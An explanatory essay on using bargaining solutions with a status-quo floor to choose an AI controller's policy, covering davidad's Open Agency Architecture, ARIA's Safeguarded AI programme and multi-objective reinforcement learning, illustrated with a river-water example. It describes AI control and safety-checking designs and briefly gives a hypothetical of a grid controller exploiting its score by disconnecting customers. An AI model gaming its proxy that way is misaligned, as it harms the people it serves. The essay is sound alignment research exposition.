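# Bargaining between stakeholders with a status-quo floor as a limit on what an AI controller may pursue

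## Open agency designs and the place of bargaining in them

Open agency designs are proposals for building a powerful AI system out of separate steps that people can inspect: modelling the world, finding out what people want, planning, checking the plan, and only then acting. The usual alternative is a single agent that does all of this internally and may have goals of its own. In an open agency design, the system that acts in the world is called the controller, and it follows a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it may meet. The people who will live with that policy want different things, so in the best-known design, software chooses it by bargaining. The software takes a formal model of each stakeholder's wishes, compares the candidate policies and picks a compromise. The bargain can include a status-quo floor, a condition that no stakeholder may get less than they would if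 the controller never went into operation. The floor is plainly relevant to fairness, but it is much less clear whether it also keeps the controller from pursuing its task to extremes.

### The trouble with searching hard

A planner searches a space of policies and returns the one with the highest score it can find. The score is a proxy for what people want. It tends to work for ordinary policies, because the people who wrote it had those in mind. A more thorough search also finds stranger policies. Some of these score well only because the proxy no longer matches what people want, and others because they rearrange a large part of the world to gain the last fraction of a point. For example, an electricity-grid controller whose score counts only blackouts would do very well by permanently disconnecting every large customer.

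Mild optimization is an attempt to get useful work out of a planner without this drift towards extremes. One old approach is satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a fixed threshold. The economist Herbert Simon brought the term into the study of decisions in the 1950s. A satisficer has no reason to seek out extreme policies, but it will accept a monstrous one if that is the first it finds that meets the threshold.

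The quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor described in 2016, closes that hole by starting from conduct that people already trust. It takes a trusted distribution of options (say, the policies that competent human operators might follow), ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction q and draws one at random from what remains. Write P(x) for the probability of policy x under the trusted distribution and Q(x) for its probability under the quantilizer. Throwing away everything but the best fraction q multiplies the probability of whatever survives by 1/q, so Q(x) never exceeds P(x)/q. Multiply both sides by any cost that is never negative, add up over all policies, and the guarantee follows:

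expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P

This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. If trusted operators cause a disaster once in a million tries and q is 1%, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand tries. However, it can only do things the trusted distribution already contains, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more and more like a maximizer. For any fixed q, it still limits ambition, meaning how far the chosen policy pushes the world towards outcomes that ordinary conduct would not reach. A bargaining procedure has no trusted distribution. It works from what people want, which may be very far from what they ordinarily do, so any limit on ambition would have to come from something else.

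### The Open Agency Architecture, step by step

The best-known open agency design comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as davidad. His *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022) sketches a system meant to "end the acute risk period", the years in which one badly built or badly used AI could cause a catastrophe, without adding risks that are "worse than the status quo". He called it an early draft. Four months later, Kolly and Segerie explained the design in plainer terms in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, which they wrote after conversations with him and which he proofread.

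The work starts with a world model, which AI services write as formal descriptions of how the relevant parts of the world behave. People review these descriptions piece by piece, much as programmers review each other's code. Since nobody can put one trustworthy probability on every unknown, the model is a credal set, meaning a set of probability distributions, and a claim about a policy has to hold across all of them. Dalrymple thought that the modelling would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible, and doubted that anyone could prove even a robot factory safe by such a method. If the commenter is right, the later steps, including bargaining, lack a sound model to work from.

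Other AI services, called elicitors, then help people express what they want in the language of the world model. Some of them search for scenarios that satisfy everything people have written down so far but that people would still detest. The result is a formal preference model for each stakeholder, which assigns each policy a number, its modelled utility. Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, outlined a small version in a May 2023 roadmap. In it, a program asks participants which features of a decision they care about, proposes a measure for each (for instance, the Gini coefficient for fairness) and then elicits a weight for every measure. Kolly and Segerie explain that in the full plan, most preferences are prohibitions, such as not raising anyone's chance of dying, and a few describe the controller's task.

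Once both models are built, reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, runs inside the world model. It aims for good performance under various weightings of the preferences, so some policies lean towards one stakeholder's wishes and others towards another's. A verified simulator searches the credal set for ways the current policy could fail and feeds those failures back into training. Powerful AI heuristics can speed up this search, and a poor heuristic can only waste computing time, not make a false proof pass. A policy that passes the safety and performance checks is acceptable.

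The bargaining solver runs next. In davidad's one-sentence description, it "calculates the utility to each stakeholder of deploying each policy" and then "selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution (with randomization from a verifiable source like drand)". Its inputs are a set of policies and the preference models, and its output is one policy, possibly chosen at random. Pareto-optimal means that no available alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Drand is a public service that publishes new random numbers at fixed intervals and lets anyone verify them. It is presumably there to stop any party from rigging the draw.

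That sentence doesn't specify which of the known bargaining solutions to use or what each party falls back on if talks fail, and a working solver needs both pieces of information. Bargaining theorists call this fallback the disagreement point, and a stakeholder's gain is their utility above it. Turan and colleagues are more definite in the 2023 roadmap. They favour the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, and split the computation into two stages. A program first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions, or a representative sample of them, and then chooses a probability for each one so that the product of expected gains is as large as possible.

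A hypothetical case shows why the solver might choose a lottery. Two stakeholders face policy A, worth 10 to one and 0 to the other, policy B, worth 0 and 10, and policy C, worth 3 to each. Each gets 2 if there is no deal. Policy C gives each a gain of 1, so the product of the gains is 1. A coin toss between A and B gives each an expected utility of 5, an expected gain of 3, so the product is 9 and the solver returns the coin toss. After the toss, one stakeholder gets 0, which is less than the 2 they would have had without a deal.

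Dalrymple had already written code for the two-party case by then. Its disagreement point was a random dictator, a procedure that picks one party at random and lets that party choose, rather than the status quo.

The 2022 design refers explicitly to the status quo only after the solver has finished. Stakeholders then get reports on the proposed policy and on how the world would go without it. They decide whether to deploy the policy by weighted majority vote, or by another rule that a weighted majority prefers. This protects the majority, but a stakeholder who expects to lose from the policy and is outvoted has no veto. The nearest thing to a floor for each person is in Dalrymple's replies to comments, where he wants a formal safety property to secure a minimum of good things for everyone, such as resources for "at least their previous standard of living". That condition is part of the safety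 check and would apply before any bargaining starts.

The final step is to deploy a top-level policy that assigns small tasks to narrow, short-lived policies and runs under a time limit. davidad suggested that the founding coalition might set the limit at some number of decades, while Kolly and Segerie give a week as their example.

One commenter on the original post, restating a fragment of the plan, hoped that a proof holding across a whole credal set would allow only policies that do a new kind of optimization, "neither meliorization nor satisfaction and that is somehow more mild". The commenter added that Dalrymple agreed this should be possible and had it on his list of things to demonstrate. In this account the mildness comes from worst-case reasoning about the world, not from the bargaining solver.

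### Why bargain at all

One of the designers' two motives for putting a bargain at the centre was to avoid having to write down what humanity values. Giving an AI an objective that really matches what people want is called outer alignment, and many researchers regard it as unsolved. Kolly and Segerie describe the plan as "Political bargain in place of outer alignment", meaning that stakeholders negotiate the objectives and no one has to produce the single correct one. davidad made a related point when he wrote that success at this stage "does not require loading very much of human values". But Kolly and Segerie list this substitution among their criticisms, because it replaces a philosophical problem with a political one. Someone must still decide who counts as a stakeholder (they mention countries, religions, companies and people from the future), how much weight each one gets, and how to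 measure each one's gains and losses.

The other motive is recruitment. In an answer that Kolly and Segerie reprint, Dalrymple argues that rivals will be more willing to join a coalition than to race each other if they can see that the result will be "better for everyone than the status quo". Here the status quo is the race itself. A government that expects to lose the race, or expects it to end in disaster whoever wins, gains from almost any deal. If a government expects to win and come out unharmed, a bargain has to give it a great deal to leave it no worse off. Dalrymple concedes that his argument works only if decision-makers believe that even the winner faces a real chance of catastrophe, and he was more optimistic than some that many of them already did. He also grants that the design needs a substantive way to decide who gets to be a stakeholder with high bargaining power, such as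 citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.

### From blog post to government programme

Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, and became director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, is considerably less ambitious than the original idea. A "gatekeeper", built with the help of frontier AI, would check that an autonomous system keeps to agreed specifications in one domain at a time, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. In March 2024 he added a note to the old post saying that the thesis had made it largely out of date, though he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture.

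Bargaining has a smaller role in the thesis than it had before. The thesis gives a group of social scientists, under the label TA1.4, the job of suggesting "quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML" and making go or no-go decisions about each new deployment. The comparison with a world without the controller now appears separately, in Dalrymple's example of a safety specification, which sets an upper limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This resembles a status-quo floor but is narrower, since a person can lose much of what they care about without suffering what the specification defines as harm.

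Dalrymple also changed his case for rivals to cooperate, now basing it on a simple game-theoretic model. In the model, the safe route becomes attractive if it takes less than 15 years and yields more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He put current perceptions at 30 years and 3%. The model's conditions concern time and money, whereas the 2023 version relied on the terms of the bargain.

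In October 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) called for proposals for TA1.4, offering £3.4 million for two to six teams over up to 18 months. One of its listed problems is which social choice mechanisms or "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". The suggested methods include using reinforcement learning on several objectives to explore the Pareto-optimal policies and find, in a reasonable number of iterations, the one that implements the bargain, which is close to the 2022 solver.

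ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists grants to six teams, whose subjects include AI that follows the law, better formal models of society, governance of AI research organisations, privacy-preserving verification and public deliberation over specifications. Markus Brill's "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach" deals most directly with combining conflicting preferences. Brill works in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, and bargaining is only one way of doing that.

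The programme then changed course. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that he would more likely than not have selected no team for the programme's £18 million machine-learning effort. ARIA stopped the selection. This matters for bargaining because the effort was meant to develop methods for training and certifying the policies that a bargaining solver chooses among. Dalrymple expected many of the missing capabilities to arrive soon from the frontier laboratories anyway.

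The second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), sets out its new direction under Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director. Dalrymple remains as technical advisor. The £18 million has gone into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. According to ARIA's current page for the programme, the applications side now concentrates on cybersecurity, with eight projects sharing £22 million. Ammann says the programme changed direction because of the pace of AI and because a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely. The lower chance of consensus removes much of the occasion for rivals to bargain, at least for now. Her thesis still lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the concerns of TA1.4, and adds the harder case in which information about people's preferences is partial or uncertain. The programme ends in late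 2027.

No one has yet publicly demonstrated the whole pipeline, and the lack of prototypes has worried even supporters of the plan. In a later review of the 2023 explanation, one of the two people who wrote it called this lack his "number one concern" about recommending such designs to policymakers.

The work published so far is theoretical. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which ARIA supported, studies how to find lotteries acceptable to every party by asking questions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy, Brill and colleagues, September 2026) asks which options a society should consent to at all. Each person reports a utility for every option and a personal threshold of acceptability, and the method returns a set of options, which may be empty.

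Dong and colleagues protect minorities less than a status-quo floor would. Under the rule they call the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option if none of its members finds it acceptable and they all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. The larger the group, the smaller the share it needs. With ten people and a hundred options in strict order of preference, one person can block at most her nine worst, even if she finds more than nine unacceptable. A floor set at her threshold of acceptability would let her block all the options below it. The restriction matters because, by a result of the economist Hervé Moulin that Dong and colleagues cite, giving groups more veto power than their share of the population sometimes leaves no option available. They tested their rules on data from elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral decision-making. They leave the final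 choice among the surviving options to a later step, whereas Dalrymple gave that job to the bargaining solver.

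## The bargaining problem and its solutions

Economists use the term "bargaining problem" for choosing one policy, or a lottery over several, based on the parties' modelled utilities and a fallback. The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its modern form in 1950 and proposed a solution. Other well-known solutions can select a different policy from the same list.

### A river with two users

Suppose a controller divides a river's water between a city and the surrounding farmers. The designers have a preference model for each side, and five policies have passed the safety checks. If the controller never operates, each side's modelled utility is 40.

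| Policy | City | Farmers | Sum | Gains (city, farmers) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| A | 44 | 44 | 88 | 4, 4 | 16 |
| B | 70 | 50 | 120 | 30, 10 | 300 |
| C | 50 | 62 | 112 | 10, 22 | 220 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 118 | 20, 18 | 360 |
| E | 95 | 38 | 133 | 55, −2 | below the floor |

Bargaining theory defines a problem entirely by its feasible set, which contains all the utility pairs the parties can reach, and its disagreement point, which here is the status quo (40, 40). As Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, two negotiations that share both get the same answer however different they are physically, and critics have long objected to this. In the river case, the solver gives the same answer whether the farmers lose two points under E because they grow less wheat or because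 they lose an old right to the water, unless their preference model already reflects the difference.

Maximizing the sum of utilities selects E, which is very good for the city but slightly bad for the farmers, so the floor excludes it. A negotiation between people needs no separate rule for the floor, because every agreement requires everyone's consent and any party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing. In Dalrymple's design, a weighted majority decides on deployment, so the farmers may lack this power, and the solver has to impose the floor as a constraint.

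Without E, B has the largest sum, 120 against 118 for D. Nash's solution is the policy with the largest product of gains, which is D. The farmers get 50 under the sum rule and 58 under Nash's solution, and both rules respect the floor.

### Lotteries over policies

Most bargaining theory assumes that the feasible set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points lies inside it. Six separate points do not form a convex set, but lotteries over the policies add the points in between. If the controller tosses a fair coin to choose between B and D, the city's expected utility is 65 and the farmers' is 54, halfway between the two policies. Other odds give other points on the line, and lotteries over all the policies fill in a polygon.

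This relies on two assumptions, which Kıbrıs illustrates with a couple who can't agree whether to spend Sunday in the park or at the cinema. They must be able to agree to a coin toss, and each must value the toss at the average of their values for the two outcomes. The second assumption is more demanding. It doesn't hold for a farmer who would resent losing the draw, apart from getting less water, unless the modelled utility already includes that resentment.

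The controller can randomize as it goes along instead of making a separate draw before it starts. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, prove this for finite world models that never return to an earlier state. They show that the expected totals of all policies, including those that use memory and chance, fill exactly the polygon (or its equivalent in more dimensions) whose corners are the expected totals of deterministic policies. The proof uses the fact that any policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart that visits the same states and takes the same actions equally often on average, and so has the same expected totals.

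*A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that a deterministic policy can attain the best value when there is a single objective, but that this is not true in general when there are several.

If the stakeholders refuse lotteries, the solver must choose among the separate points, and Nash's solution may not be unique. For example, if B gave the farmers 52 instead of 50, B and D would tie at 360, while a coin toss between them would score 25 × 15 = 375. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex bargaining problems*, survey how the main solutions and their axioms carry over to such cases.

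### Nash's solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two highly rational people who know each other's tastes and bargain equally well. It represents their preferences with the utilities of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which come from a person's choices between gambles. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, so the utilities have no natural zero or unit. Nash set the zero at the point of no cooperation, so his utilities are the gains listed in the river table.

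Rather than model the haggling, he wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. In Kıbrıs's formulation there are four:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement is always Pareto-optimal, as Dalrymple's design also requires.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same gain.
- Scale invariance: a change in the units or zero of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
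- Contraction independence: if some options disappear and the chosen one is still available, it remains the choice. Many authors call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Only one rule meets all four. Writing uᵢ for the utility of party i and dᵢ for that party's utility at the disagreement point, the rule is:

maximize (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ), with every uᵢ at least dᵢ

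The proof for two parties starts by moving the disagreement point to (0, 0) and rescaling each party's utility so that the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have coordinates that add up to more than 2. If one did, the line segment from it to (1, 1) would also lie in the convex feasible set, and points on that segment near (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric region bounded by the line where the coordinates add up to 2. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality together force the answer (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also the answer for the feasible set, and scale invariance lets us undo the rescaling.

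The product's main advantage for a solver that works with preference models is that units cancel out when options are compared. Moving from D to B multiplies the city's gain by 1.5 and the farmers' gain by 0.56. The product of those factors is 0.84, which is below 1, so the rule ranks D above B. Tripling every number in the farmers' model would not change either factor.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have nine objects between them and no money. In the solution, Bill gives up his book, whip, ball and bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so if Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18. But the gains would be more lopsided, and their product would fall to 14 × 4 = 56.

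Nash's rule gives worse terms to people who dislike risk. Kıbrıs describes a country that is negotiating to join the European Union and wants to keep a high tariff on European goods, which the Union wants to lower. If each side's utility is linear in the tariff, Nash's rule sets the tariff at half the maximum. If the country becomes more risk-averse, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the tariff falls to a third of the maximum. In general, a party's payoff rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. If an AI system learns utilities from people's choices and applies Nash's rule to them, cautious stakeholders will tend to get worse terms because they are cautious.

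Designers can also give the parties unequal bargaining power by raising each party's gain to an exponent that reflects its weight. If the city counts twice as much as the farmers, the solver maximizes the city's gain squared times the farmers' gain. This product is 9,000 at B and 7,200 at D, so the solver chooses B.

The disagreement point matters as much as the weights. If the city already had 50 without the controller, B would again beat D, by 20 × 10 = 200 to 10 × 18 = 180. Parties therefore have a reason to improve their own fallback or damage the other side's. Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses a rule that derives the fallback from what each side could do to the other. Under this rule, a party can demand $500 if it acquires a weapon that it can use without harming itself and that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid. A fixed status quo removes that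 incentive, provided nobody can worsen it before the bargaining starts.

### The rival solutions

Suppose engineers improve policy B so that it gives the farmers 54 instead of 50 and still gives the city 70. Nash's product at B is now 30 × 14 = 420, so the solver picks B instead of D, and the farmers get 54 instead of 58. They end up worse off even though the only change was that B became better for them.

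*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which rules this out. If the set expands so that one party can get more at each level of the other's utility, and the other's best possible result doesn't change, the first party must not end up worse off. The paper's solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get in any agreement above the floor. In the river case, the largest possible gains are 30 for the city and 22 for the farmers. Among single policies, D comes closest to equal fractions, with 0.67 for the city and 0.82 for the farmers, and it remains the choice after engineers improve B.

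The drawback is that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is sensitive to options that nobody was going to use. With lotteries over A to D, it mixes D and B and gives the farmers an expected utility of 56.3. If a regulator removes C, the farmers' largest possible gain falls from 22 to 18, the odds shift towards B, and their expected utility falls to 54.6, even though the original lottery is still available and never included C. The choice between the two rules depends mainly on whether one sees C as irrelevant or as evidence of how much the farmers are giving up.

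The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain, as large as possible. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) derives it, along with versions in which the gains keep some other fixed ratio, from axioms like Nash's. The egalitarian solution satisfies contraction independence, and no party loses when the options improve, but it is not scale invariant. If the designers triple every number in the farmers' model, the solver moves from D to B, where both sides now gain 30. The sum under the floor is not scale invariant either, but the same tripling moves it in the opposite direction, from B to C, because each unit of water for the farmers now adds three times as much to the total.

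These two rules need a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which a preference model based on choices between gambles doesn't provide. Designers would have to choose a common scale, for instance by setting each person's best outcome at 100 and worst at 0, and that choice affects who gets the water.

There is still a serious argument for the sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) recounts a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too and treats individuals symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. Then society must rank lotteries by the sum of individual utilities. Nash's product violates the condition that society ranks lotteries by expected utility. In the river case, the lottery with the highest product gives D a 7/8 chance and B a 1/8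 chance. Its product is 361.25, compared with 360 for D alone and 300 for B alone. An expected-utility ranking never places a lottery above its best prize. A defender of Nash can answer that a group may reasonably value a lottery for giving both sides a chance, but this makes fairness an aim in its own right, which Harsanyi's conditions leave out.

The table below shows the result of applying each rule to the river example. The figures exclude E, even as an unlikely outcome of a lottery, though a floor that only had to hold on average would allow it as one.

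| Rule | Single policy | Best lottery over A to D | Expected utilities (city, farmers) | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | D | 7/8 D, 1/8 B | 61.3, 57.0 | Individual monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | D | 18/23 D, 5/23 B | 62.2, 56.3 | Contraction independence |
| Egalitarian | D | 6/7 D, 1/7 C | 58.6, 58.6 | Scale invariance |
| Sum under the floor | B | B | 70, 50 | Scale invariance, individual monotonicity |

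*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to machine learning that must serve several groups. It extends the solution to more than two groups by maximizing the smallest fraction of its largest possible gain that any group obtains. With more than two groups, this can give several answers, and some of them may be worse than necessary for a group that isn't the worst off. Maximizing the smallest gain has the same flaw even with two parties. If the only policies were A and another worth (44, 60), the smallest gain would be 4 in both cases, so the rule would not favor the second policy, even though it gives the farmers 16 more points and leaves no one worse off. A solver therefore needs a second step that raises the other parties' gains once the worst-off party can gain no more.

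### How a solver finds the policy

In a real case, the world model allows an enormous number of policies instead of five, and most are of no interest. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each stakeholder, so each policy has one expected total per stakeholder instead of a single score. The method tries to find the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal policies, and the solver then searches it for the bargain.

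The simplest way to find a point on the frontier is to fix a weight for each stakeholder, add up the weighted rewards and run an ordinary planner on the total. Different weights lead to different policies, and if the frontier is convex, this method can reach all its corners. In the river case, with E excluded, the corners are C, D and B.

Finding the Nash solution takes a further search. Maximizing the product of gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, and over a convex set any local maximum of that sum is also the global maximum, which makes the search easier. At each step, a program can weight every stakeholder by one divided by their current gain, run the planner with those weights, and mix a little of the resulting policy into the current lottery. Starting from D, the weights are 1/20 for the city and 1/18 for the farmers. At these weights D scores 2.00 and B scores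 2.06, so the program adds some B. When the lottery reaches seven parts D to one part B, D and B both score 2 at the updated weights, C scores 1.76, and the search stops. Throughout, the program has to prevent the planner from choosing E, which would score 2.47 at the final weights.

For the egalitarian solution, the search is over the weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the best achievable weighted total is a convex function of the weights, and that minimizing it gives the weights at which an ordinary planner attains the max-min value. In the river case, B has the highest total gain under equal weights but leaves the farmers well behind, so the search shifts weight to the farmers until it reaches 2/7 for the city and 5/7 for the farmers. At those weights, C and D tie with a weighted total of 18.57, and only one mixture of the two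 gives each side exactly that gain. The planner can't find that mixture from the weights alone, because every mixture of C and D has the same weighted total.

These methods assume that the planner finds the best policy for any weights, but large problems usually allow only approximate answers. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee for this more realistic case. Its algorithm trains one component to choose actions and another to estimate how good they are, and explores the frontier by varying the weights. The number of samples it needs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times the data. The guarantee covers Pareto-stationary policies, on which no small adjustment helps every stakeholder at once, though a bigger change might.

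ARIA's call for proposals suggests offline methods, which learn from records of past operation instead of experimenting on the real system. That is sensible for a river, but the records may not cover the compromise the solver is looking for. *MODULI* (2024), which the call cites, addresses this with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, which plans a course of action for whatever weights the user sets. An extra module handles weights outside the training data. In tests on datasets with complete and incomplete coverage of the possible weights, it approximated the frontier well and extended it. But the test systems had only a few state variables, and the authors warn that nonlinear preferences may bring new difficulties, which is relevant here because Nash's product is nonlinear.

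The algorithm of Dima and colleagues, also on ARIA's list, could carry out a bargain once the solver has found it. Its user specifies a convex region, called an aspiration set, in which the expected totals must fall. The algorithm picks one more deterministic reference policy than the number of quantities it tracks, so three for the river. The results of these policies form a triangle that must overlap the aspiration set. At each step, the algorithm chooses actions that keep the target within reach, then updates the target after seeing what happened. The aspiration set can be a single point, so a solver could pass the algorithm the Nash result (61.25, 57) and get a policy that achieves it in expectation. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model, which is a problem if that model describes a whole society.

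Sometimes the options are separate deals, and neither lotteries nor planning in a world model applies. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) includes a solver for such cases. It assumes that a central planner assigns the outcome and ignores the order of moves. The solver treats every possible action as a yes-or-no variable and uses mixed-integer programming to find the deal with the largest sum of payoffs and the deal with the largest product. The search for the largest product uses logarithms, which are undefined at zero, so it requires every payoff to be at least slightly above zero. This acts as a strict floor. If no deal gives every party a gain, the search returns nothing, and a designer has to decide what happens next.

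### Experiments with learned preferences

Researchers have already used these rules to train real models, mostly with training objectives in the role of the parties. As *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) recounts, Navon and colleagues showed in 2022 that multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks with shared parameters, can be framed as a bargaining game. Each task pulls the parameters in its own direction, its gradient gᵢ, and a small update Δ improves task i by about gᵢ·Δ. The fallback is no update at all, so this improvement is the task's gain. Among updates of a fixed size, the one with the largest product of gains is a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights αᵢ that satisfy

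αᵢ × (gᵢ·Δ) = 1 for every task i

A task that gains little therefore gets a large weight. If two tasks' gradients are at right angles and one is ten times as long, the longer one gets a tenth of the other's weight, and the two tasks contribute equally. This scale invariance keeps a task from dominating just because its loss is measured in larger units. *Expert Merging* uses the same method to combine the specialised parts of a language model, so the bargainers are parts of one network.

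*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses Navon's weights to train language models on several reward functions. At each step, the program samples several answers to each prompt, scores them on every objective, computes one gradient per objective and solves for the weights. When the weights satisfy the equation above, each update improves every objective a little, so the floor rises as the model improves. But the program keeps each weight within a fixed range for numerical stability. A weight at its limit no longer satisfies the equation, so an objective can get worse at that step.

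Experiments with people's preferences are closer to the bargaining step that davidad described. Most start from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to score well on it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reports that in 2024 Zhong and colleagues learned a separate reward for each party from a fixed set of comparisons, then optimized one shared policy for Nash, utilitarian or egalitarian welfare. The same year, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which learns one reward model per group and trains the language model to raise the lowest score among the groups.

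MaxMin-RLHF works badly for small minorities, the groups that would seem to need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) varied a minority group's share of the feedback and measured the average score each group received. The minority's scores dropped significantly as its share fell, and came near the majority's only when it supplied about 20% of the feedback. This is probably because the rule can protect a group only as well as its reward model represents it, and a small group supplies little data for that model. In the river case, even a perfectly fair solver would shortchange the farmers if they had answered one question for every twenty that the city answered.

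A natural response is to ask some people more questions than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proposes a method for dividing a budget of human and AI labels among different kinds of people, using a welfare function that measures how well each kind is represented. The method provably finds the best division according to its own estimates, with its predictions held fixed, but the quality of the resulting policy has to be tested by experiment.

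MaxMin-RLHF also has a penalty for moving far from its starting model. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same penalty in the utilitarian version, where training maximizes expected total utility minus a measure of the distance from a reference policy. Any restraint in these systems may therefore come from the penalty, so their results are weak evidence of how a bargaining rule behaves without one.

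*Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min as the extreme case of a wider family of rules. It also considers groups that each combine the objectives in their own way and have a target set, the results they would accept. One of the two training goals, called consensus, is to bring the expected rewards as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. If the city and the farmers both insisted on at least 55, D would be the only single policy in that region. If each asked only for the status quo, the status quo would already be in the region, and there would be no reason to change it.

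Nash's solution can also emerge without a solver. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a generative model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs after users with different tastes have selected among them. If the tastes are far enough apart, the model settles on the distribution that maximizes a weighted Nash product. Suppose there are two groups with weights q and 1 − q, and a fraction a of the outputs suits the first group while the rest suits the second. The product is then a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q), which is largest when a = q. In a simulation with the groups' favourite outputs at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the match with this prediction improved quickly with distance and was essentially perfect at 5. The result is a lottery of the kind that the river solver might choose, and a user whose group has 30% of the weight gets an unsuitable output 70% of the time.

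Alignment research also uses "Nash" in a different sense. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples several answers from a language model, estimates how often people prefer each answer to each of the others, and computes the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to name the preferred answer. No party in this game has a utility of its own or a fallback. If a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, that answer is always chosen, however much the minority dislikes it.

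The lending case in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) is closest to the river case. A bank, an applicant and a regulator each have an expected reward for every possible decision on a loan, given what the lender knows about the applicant. The bank wants repayment, the applicant wants the money, and the regulator wants a stable financial system that still gives credit to vulnerable people. Each also has a disagreement payoff. The program can choose by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which maximizes the smallest fraction of its possible gain that any party receives. The researchers wrote all three reward functions, so the case tests the rule on preferences that are correct by construction.

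## What the status-quo floor promises

Every result in the river example depended on the farmers' fallback of 40. If it had been 30, the sum rule would have chosen E, which gives them 38 and so would have cleared the floor. Someone therefore has to decide which world the fallback describes before the floor can protect anybody, and Dalrymple has described that world differently at different times.

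### Which world is the status quo?

The status quo could mean the world as it stood on the day of the bargain. Dalrymple's wish for everyone to keep at least the standard of living they had before fits this reading.

Another possible status quo is the future without powerful AI. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (August 2023), Dalrymple restated his plan as answers to thirteen problems and defined the status quo as the trajectory "in which no powerful AI systems take any actions". In a comment below the list, he said the baseline for a Pareto improvement is "no superintelligence", and that his random dictator would choose only among policies that improve on that baseline. The last possibility is the AI race, the status quo he had in mind when he argued that rivals would prefer to join a coalition.

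A floor set at what stakeholders have today can be very different from one set at what they would have without the controller. Suppose the controller will run for ten years, and a canal already under construction would raise the farmers from 40 to 50 without the controller. Policy A gives them 44, which is 4 more than they have today but 6 less than they would have had. Now suppose instead that the river is drying up and the farmers are heading for 30. A floor frozen at 40 excludes policy E, although E would give them 38, which is 8 more than they would otherwise have.

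The 2022 design changes its baseline partway through, from a relative standard to an absolute one. Its safety check scores features that should all stay near zero if people are to be safe. In a footnote, davidad says that for a fixed period after deployment, while the controller builds "planetary-scale infrastructure", only the effect of its own actions on those features would count. A famine that was coming anyway would not count against the controller during that period, but one a few years later would, whatever its cause. This is reasonable, since a new controller can't fix everything at once.

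### What research on side effects found about baselines

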